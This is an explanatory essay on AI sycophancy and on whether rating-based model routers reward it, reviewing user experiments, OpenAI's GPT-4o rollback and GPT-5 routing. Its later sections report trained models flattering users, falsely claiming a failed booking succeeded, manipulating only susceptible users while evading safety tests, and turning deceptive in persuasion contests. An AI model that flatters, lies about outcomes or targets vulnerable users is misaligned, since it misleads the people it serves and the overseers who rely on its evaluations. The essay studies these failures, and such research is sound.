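A gap of 0.46 points is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the published confidence interval. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. That would correspond to roughly 65 points on Arena's scale if votes worked the same way.

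The sycophantic replies also affected participants' judgement. After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its ratings but did not protect readers from its influence.

For the imagined disputes, Reddit's verdict is some evidence that the sycophantic reply was less accurate. The live chats had no such check. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The second version would therefore condemn even someone who had behaved well. Participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot partly because they reasonably disliked unfair criticism.

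*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference on political topics in three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the groups. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or GPT-4o with no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added models from Anthropic and Google.

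People consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and chose them when they could. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes findings that people also rated the sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use those chatbots again. They thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of newspapers, in which readers treat agreement with their own beliefs as a sign that a source is reliable.

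The changes in opinion were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty in them by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots offered facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, but validation drove enjoyment. A provider could therefore give users a balanced set of facts and keep much of what they enjoy. Ratings alone would give it little reason to balance the facts, but doing so would not lower its ratings much either, since the slant was not what people enjoyed.

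### Sycophancy against neutrality

People who dislike a chatbot that condemns them might be happy with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, presented without labels and in random order. They ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any validating language. After three turns with each chatbot, participants picked the one they would most like to continue with.

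People chose the sycophantic chatbot in 54.6% of cases, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots were chosen in about 25% and 20%. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

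So at least some users seem to know that the answer they enjoy most may not be the most objective. An intermediary might therefore get different votes if it asked "Which answer was most useful?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" But people's stated reasons may be unreliable, and in the longer experiment described next, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

That experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each participant either to 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where sycophantic and neutral answers were most likely to differ.

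Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. A user who noticed being less satisfied would have little reason to blame the chatbot, so this dissatisfaction is unlikely to show up in its ratings.

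About 84% of the people assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. This is weak evidence about whether people would return by choice, because the researchers paid a bonus for finishing.

Sycophantic chatbots also appear less harmful when compared with neutral chatbots rather than critical ones. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Iyer similarly reports that ordinary GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme in the politics experiments.

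Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses the work by Cheng and colleagues and makes the general point that whether a chatbot is harmful or beneficial depends on what would have happened otherwise. For a router, the alternatives are the other models it can choose from. Few providers sell a chatbot that condemns its users, so the preference for sycophancy over criticism probably overstates how much traffic a sycophantic model would gain.

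### More sycophancy against less

The experiment closest to a choice between real products is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much money to share with a stranger.

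Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the sycophantic one was also told to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o in half of its conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the other half.

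The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. It was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Yet it moved people away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this by comparing people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as giving the stranger more, with people who leaned towards a lower one:

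change in polarisation = β₁ − β₂

Here β₁ is the chatbot's effect on the choices of people leaning high, and β₂ is its effect on those of people leaning low. A positive result means that the chatbot widened the gap between the two groups. The estimates were −0.113 and 0.103 standard deviations, so the gap narrowed by 0.216, or about a fifth of its original size. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

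On tasks with a right answer, people who used the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people with no chatbot, probably because even a chatbot that favours the user's side raises some points the user had overlooked. With the more sycophantic version, the gap between the groups was about the same as with no chatbot. That version also raised people's confidence more than the baseline did and tended to reduce errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant.

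After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and their enjoyment from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

| Change | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
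| More sycophantic instead of baseline | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 percentage points |

The effects of extra sycophancy are tiny, and the last one falls just short of statistical significance. Its confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.1, which still makes substantial demand for more sycophancy unlikely in these tasks.

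Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their baseline chatbot was typical. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted how many considerations in each first reply supported the user's leaning. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced version.

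Models released since 2024 showed a small upward trend in sycophancy that could easily be chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the enhanced chatbot. The paper dates from May 2026, so the survey does not cover later models. The survey also included only first replies, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced but yields when the user objects.

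### Comparison, topic and dose

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Researchers | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | Topic | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One that disapproved of the user | Personal conflicts | The sycophantic one |
| Rathje and colleagues | One that challenged the user | Politics | The sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral one and a challenging one | Personal advice | The sycophantic one |
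| Conlon and Schwardmann | One that was already agreeable | 30 mostly economic decisions | The less sycophantic one, slightly |

These results are compatible, because someone can prefer support to neutrality and still find constant support unhelpful.

The topic probably matters as well. The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study included moral ones, but they had little bearing on whether the participant was a good friend or had the right politics. In many of them, participants also earned more for a better answer, which gave them a reason to value help over praise. Before their conversations, participants were more interested in consulting a chatbot about complex tasks and tasks with a right answer than about moral or strategic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved.

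The researchers also measured different things. Approving of someone's behaviour, endorsing their politics and selecting arguments for their side can all count as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found five ways of measuring sycophancy, which they say limits comparison between studies. For example, a flattering reply with balanced arguments would score high on a measure of flattery but low on a measure of one-sidedness.

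Nobody has yet tested four or five levels of sycophancy on the same topics, which would separate these explanations. For now, the difference in comparison seems the most important of the three, because it is the largest difference between the designs and requires no assumption about what people value in each topic.

### If ratings peak at a moderate level

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. Under this hypothesis, ratings first rise and then fall as a model becomes more supportive.

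In the experiment, users preferred a chatbot with 62% supporting considerations to one with 77%. If ratings peak at some percentage and fall equally fast on either side, the peak must be below the midpoint of those two figures, about 70%. It could be at 65%, or at an even-handed 50%. The experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so we don't know whether users would have liked one better.

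Other evidence suggests that flattery can backfire. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes the complementary finding that sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found it inauthentic.

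Noshin and colleagues also searched 3,600 Reddit posts from the second half of 2025, with about 140,000 comments, for discussions of sycophancy. Many users found the praise irritating. Some tested for sycophancy by proposing deliberately bad ideas or asking a rival model the same question. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation and valued it. People who post about sycophancy are hardly typical users, but the range of reactions suggests that the peak varies by person and mood.

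A router that selected on ratings would push models towards the level of sycophancy that users rate highest, whether the models started above or below it. This would limit sycophancy, which is better than the endless escalation that some critics fear, but accuracy could be higher at a different level. A router that learned the preferences of each user or topic could send a programmer to a blunt model and a lonely person to one that never disagrees.

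If the peak exists, providers have more freedom than it might seem, because a curve is almost flat near its top. Suppose the baseline chatbot was exactly at the peak, and usefulness falls with the square of the distance from it:

loss in usefulness = 0.067 × (distance / 15.3)²

Distance is measured in percentage points of supporting considerations, and the numbers in the formula are set to match the measured drop of 0.067 points. A provider that cut its share of supporting considerations from 62% to 57% would lose about 0.007 points on the five-point scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a router would need around 160,000 ratings of each model to detect that difference reliably. A provider could therefore make its model somewhat more balanced and lose almost no traffic, at least until the router had collected a very large number of ratings.

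Because of the same flatness, a model that is slightly too sycophantic loses little in ratings. A more capable model can be even more sycophantic and still get higher ratings. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points, while extra sycophancy lowered ratings by only 0.07. If the two effects are additive, a newer model with the sycophantic instructions would still beat an older one without them by about 0.11 points. A router that used only the total rating would send users to the sycophantic model, which would be the right choice if those two were the only options.

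In personal advice, ratings may peak at a higher level of sycophancy. People in the choice experiment picked the most supportive of the three chatbots most often, so the results don't show where ratings would start to fall. But 45% chose one of the other two. A router that sent everyone to the overall favourite would serve those people badly, while one that learned each person's taste would still give the sycophantic version to slightly more than half of all users.

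### How agreeable evidence raises confidence without adding knowledge

A preference for agreement would matter less if users learned from their mistakes and rated answers accordingly. Batista and Griffiths explain why a sycophantic chatbot can prevent this, even for a user who reasons perfectly and doesn't want flattery.

In their account, the user forms a guess and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with evidence drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with evidence of the kind that would turn up if the guess were true. The user applies Bayes' rule in both cases:

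p(guess | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | guess) × p(guess)

The calculation is correct, but the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose its evidence independently of the guess.

In a made-up example, a user wants to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "rises by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. The true rule is "any three even numbers", and one in ten such sets is assumed to rise by two. The user guesses "rises by two", and a sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12. An example that rises by two is certain under the guess but has only a 10% chance under the true rule, so the user's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 50% to 91%. After three such examples, it is 99.9%.

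Across many users, nothing has been learned. Half guess "rises by two" and end up 91% sure of it. The other half guess "any even numbers" and see random even numbers. One in ten of them happens to get a set that rises by two, and also becomes 91% sure of the wrong rule, while the rest discard it. The average belief in the wrong rule is then

0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.50

which is where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. If the chatbot had ignored everyone's guesses and drawn from the true rule, the average belief in the wrong one would have dropped to 9% after a single example. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model with a similar result, in which an ideal reasoner spirals into false confidence as the chatbot affirms bolder and bolder versions of an idea.

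Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with the same number puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and stated their confidence in the guess. In each later round, they received a new set of numbers from GPT-5.1. The table shows how many had found the rule by the third round.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Offered random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
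| Offered sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about the numbers | 11.8% |
| Offered sets that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did no better than the one built to confirm guesses, and it raised confidence by a similar amount. The success rate with random sets was five times the rate with the default chatbot. The difference between confirming and contradicting sets could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of unbiased examples than for that of contradiction. The chatbot that only praised people did not have the lowest success rate. As in the politics experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the praise.

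In the group that saw random sets, 16.1% dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot kept confirming. People may have found it discouraging to see their ideas fail. A router that treated abandoned conversations as a sign of dissatisfaction would have penalised the chatbot people learned most from.

A chatbot that makes users more confident in a wrong answer is a worse problem for ratings than users simply not knowing the right one. It makes the error harder to notice, because a user who is 99% sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it and is likely to give it a thumbs-up. For example, an investor who wrongly believes they have broken even, and is given three examples of funds that fell and then recovered, may become too confident to check the arithmetic.

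The effect depends on the chatbot being the user's main source of evidence. In the number puzzle, participants had no other evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people could think the problem through themselves, and more than a third of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised went against their leaning. They may also have discounted its praise. Each of these puts them in a better position than the user in the Bayesian model.

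### Choosing between providers under a router

None of these experiments had people choose repeatedly between competing providers. The researchers decided which chatbot people used, and a high rating didn't bring a chatbot more users. The chatbots they compared were mostly the same models with different instructions, whereas a provider competing for traffic could retrain its model after every round of ratings.

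Two experiments came fairly close to showing what people would choose after acting on a chatbot's advice and living with the results. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots, but only once and after a few minutes with each. Conlon and Schwardmann let people keep or change their chatbot, but those who wanted a change couldn't know what the next one would be like.

Repeated use could strengthen or weaken people's preference for sycophantic answers. Users may leave a chatbot whose advice cost them money, and they may stop believing praise if they hear that every idea is brilliant. But in the three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and a router that changes models between questions makes it hard for users to know which model gave a bad answer.

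A direct test would give people questions with known answers and divide the people between two routers, one sending traffic to the best-rated models and the other to the most accurate. Several teams would adjust their models between rounds to win more traffic. Half of the users would learn the right answer before rating. If users' ability to detect wrong answers matters as much as the theory predicts, the router based on ratings should lose accuracy mainly among users who were not told the answer. The test would need to be large, because distinguishing a 51% share from an even split takes about 10,000 votes.

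## What providers did when user approval was the target

In April 2025, the same month Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence in training ChatGPT. It withdrew the resulting model within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the release tested training on approval at a far larger scale than any experiment.

### The GPT-4o update

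OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting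 sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores the blunt answer to the investor (down 50%, then up 50%) one point above the flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores it three points below. If thumbs have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the blunt answer leads by

(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

When w rises from 20% to 30%, the blunt answer goes from leading by 0.2 to trailing by 0.2. Training then reinforces the flattery instead of the blunt answer, even though the main signal still has 70% of the weight.

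In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

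The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

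Approval influenced the model through training and then through the decision to release it, without a router. It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI describes its findings as an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same update without that signal. In the A/B test, users approved of a version that OpenAI soon judged harmful, so a router comparing the two versions on the same ratings would probably have sent more traffic to the sycophantic one.

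### GPT-5 and the people who wanted GPT-4o back

According to its *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI made its next major model, GPT-5, less sycophantic by collecting prompts that would normally lead a model to over-agree and training the model not to. On prompts written to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's preliminary figures for real conversations, in which sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

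OpenAI, which has data on hundreds of millions of users, also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction, though it said GPT-5's other improvements made up for this. A router that sends more traffic to providers with higher user satisfaction could therefore discourage them from reducing sycophancy.

GPT-5 came with a router that sent each ChatGPT request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI trained the router on preference rates, measured correctness, and when users switched models. Switching is an ambiguous signal because a user may switch when an answer was wrong, took too long, or was right but unwelcome. Measured correctness could help distinguish these cases, but only for questions whose answers OpenAI could check.

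When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes many complaints from people who had lost a tool they relied on for work or felt they had lost a companion. One Reddit post, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, received 10,000 upvotes. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users also disliked having no control over which model answered, and that OpenAI had to fix faults in the routing. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return.

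Users had several reasons to complain other than wanting sycophancy. GPT-4o was familiar and warm, and the early router sometimes picked the wrong model. The protest may also have come from a small minority. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so 10,000 upvotes amount to one for every 70,000 of them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

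### Why the router disappeared for most users

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing requests from users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. OpenAI said it made the change to maximise choice.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays reporting by WIRED, gives a different reason. According to an unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The added expense probably mattered as well, since free users don't pay for these longer answers. Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among $20 Plus subscribers. OpenAI told WIRED that user feedback showed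 people on the two cheaper plans preferred the ordinary chat experience.

If the source is right, daily use pushed OpenAI towards less capable answers without any flattery, because users notice a long wait more easily than a subtle mistake. The loss of accuracy was probably modest, since even with the router only 7% of free use involved reasoning. But choosing the reasoning model by hand is a weak replacement for the router, because under 1% of free users did so before it was introduced.

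OpenAI made a similar trade in January 2026, when it shortened the standard thinking time of its reasoning model after finding that users preferred faster responses. In March it made automatic switching optional for paying users. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, most paying users set the amount of thinking themselves with a slider, and automatic extra thinking remained a setting in ChatGPT Business.

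### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one training signal among several and stopped after one bad release. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when user approval is the only signal and training continues until approval stops rising.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another AI model supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down those users might give, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the results. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When users asked about politics,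 it learned to agree strongly with whatever position they seemed to hold, however extreme.

In another setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The users could not detect the lie before rating the answer, so training on their ratings rewarded it.

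Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment the descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

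A router would have difficulty rewarding a model for manipulating only susceptible users, but training could easily produce this behavior. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 50% to 100% among the 2% of users who are susceptible. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, say from 70% to 71%, and a router would need roughly 17,000 ratings of each model to distinguish that from chance. Training compares different answers to the same kind of user, so the relevant difference is the 50 points among susceptible users rather than the one-point change in the overall average.

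Attempts to prevent the damage had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to catch. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference at all.

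The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one several times larger. But all of these models are old and small by current standards, and the simulated users were easier to exploit than most people. The experiments show how extreme the results of training on approval alone can be. A provider that combines approval with checks on accuracy and safety should get a milder result, as OpenAI did.

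### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over audiences in three simulated contests: selling products, campaigning for election, and writing social media posts.

| Contest | Gain in success | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
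| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The increases in the table are relative, so the 188.6% rise in the last row would turn one misleading post in 100 into about three.

Success in these contests, as with a router, depends on beating rivals. But a router's users rate answers for their own use, while the models in these contests wrote messages to persuade other people. A shopper reading an advertisement expects some exaggeration and has no reason to reward the advertiser for candour. The results are therefore better evidence about businesses that use AI to win customers than about people who ask it for advice.

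### Ratings given after the consequences

If people approve of bad answers because they rate them too early, a provider could ask for the rating later. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and most users never report back. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. An evaluator receives advice from an AI consultant, sees a simulation of what would happen next, and then rates the advice. The model trains on these ratings.

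In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way were significantly more useful than models trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. Some evidence suggested that the benefit carried over to tasks outside the training. These results support the theory that detectability matters, since the evaluators' values stayed the same and only their knowledge changed.

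If this raised detectability from 0.1 to 0.5, the best share of effort to devote to accuracy would rise from 14% to 80% in the illustrative model of a provider's effort, with the same values as before. But that assumes the simulation is right. An AI model that wrongly treats a medicine as safe would simulate a healthy patient, and the evaluator would approve of the bad advice with more confidence. *RLHS* also notes that a simple simulation may miss the effects of decisions that unfold over many stages, such as a career change.

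### Does sycophancy come from approval at all?

Developers usually build a chatbot in three main stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from a large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers to instructions. In preference training, the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, but few had tested models from the earlier stages.

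Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three small models whose developers had published a version from every training stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how readily it validates people who ask for personal advice, avoids giving them direct guidance and accepts their assumptions. The table gives the average across the three models.

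| Stage | Abandons a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Flatters in personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After preference training | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final version | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Across all nine, the average rise was about 0.3 points. One of the largest later increases came from a different kind of training, which rewards answers a computer can check. After this final stage, OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions 11.7 points more often.

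Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. Examples from fine-tuning and preference training triggered it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. For every model, the four datasets that triggered this pattern most strongly came from fine-tuning. They tended to contain subjective material, named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

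These findings don't rule out user approval as a partial cause. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones. Many of the fine-tuning examples were also written by leading commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. A commercial model could learn a tendency to agree from users' ratings, then pass it to another company's product through the examples it writes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this route.

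The three small models also learned from fixed collections of paired answers. OpenAI added live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a training process that already rewarded several other things, and Williams and colleagues collected new approval data after every round of training. A single pass through a fixed dataset gives a model fewer chances to learn what pleases people.

### When voters reward agreement

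In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked directly at what people had preferred. They used an AI grader to judge how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The second judgment matters because a model that agrees with a true claim is being accurate.

They graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human judgements, including one of Chatbot Arena votes. In 51.8% of the Arena cases, the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% and less agreeable in 19.8%. So when the two differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time, which would be worth roughly 63 points on Arena's scale.

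Much of that preference was reasonable, since people liked answers that agreed with valid claims. But it was strongest where agreement did the most harm, when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In those cases, voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The gap was also about twice as large in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) as in low-stakes ones (7.8 points). Different models usually wrote the two answers, so some of these gaps may reflect other qualities of the more agreeable models.

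The result depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. In Community Alignment, a dataset from a project on diverse values, annotators in five countries compared answers. The overall gap was only 1.5 points, and it was slightly negative for invalid moral claims. An intermediary could therefore get ratings that reward sycophancy less by recruiting and instructing raters carefully. Arena's open voting is cheaper and closer to what users like, but that closeness also leaves it more exposed to sycophancy.

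Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured two other sources of pressure. Providers can also use AI judges to score answers during training. The researchers deliberately picked 20 appealing values that were likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring rules for each from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. For each value, they trained a small Llama model once with rules that favoured it and once with rules that favoured its opposite. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposites. The rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". When the team picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Replacing users with AI judges therefore removes the pressure only if someone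 checks the scoring rules.

Personal information had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a paragraph describing the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Every model became more agreeable, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. The users in the study were invented, so its figures measure how sensitive the models are to personal information but can't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

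### How much ratings can shape a model

Both 2026 studies weaken the claim that models flatter people simply because raters reward it. Yang and colleagues found that preference training usually adds little sycophancy, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that most preference data favor agreement only mildly, and that part of this preference is justified. The GPT-4o update shows that ratings can still have a strong effect when a provider gives them more weight. How much approval shapes a model therefore depends largely on the provider's choices, including which example answers it trains on.

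Once models are finished, the origin of their sycophancy matters less, because a router based on ratings can send more traffic to the more sycophantic model whatever the cause. If a model is more sycophantic only because its developer fine-tuned it on more cheerful examples, and it then gets more traffic, the developer may conclude that those examples were a good idea. Ratings could therefore influence fine-tuning even if no provider trains on them.

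Removing approval from training would also leave a lot of sycophancy. The three open models sided with users' opinions in 72% of cases after pre-training alone. A provider that wants a less sycophantic model has to train against it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and pay for that work even if it doesn't raise the model's ratings.

### What holds providers back

In April 2025, public backlash led OpenAI to reverse the GPT-4o update within five days of starting to release it. The new model's flattery was so absurd that people could see it. An update that raised sycophancy by a few percentage points would be much harder to notice, and a provider could make several of them. In August, public pressure led OpenAI to restore the older, more sycophantic model just as quickly. Backlash discourages sudden changes that people dislike, whether those changes increase or reduce sycophancy.

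Business customers should be a steadier influence, because many of them can check what they buy. A company that uses AI to process invoices will eventually find the errors in its accounts. There seems to be no published evidence of how much this affects how providers train their models. Automatic extra thinking lasted longest in ChatGPT Business, which may be a sign of this influence, but business customers also pay more, which covers the cost of slower answers. Not all business customers check for accuracy, either. Based on El and Zou's results, a firm that judges its AI-written advertisements by sales would end up rewarding deception.

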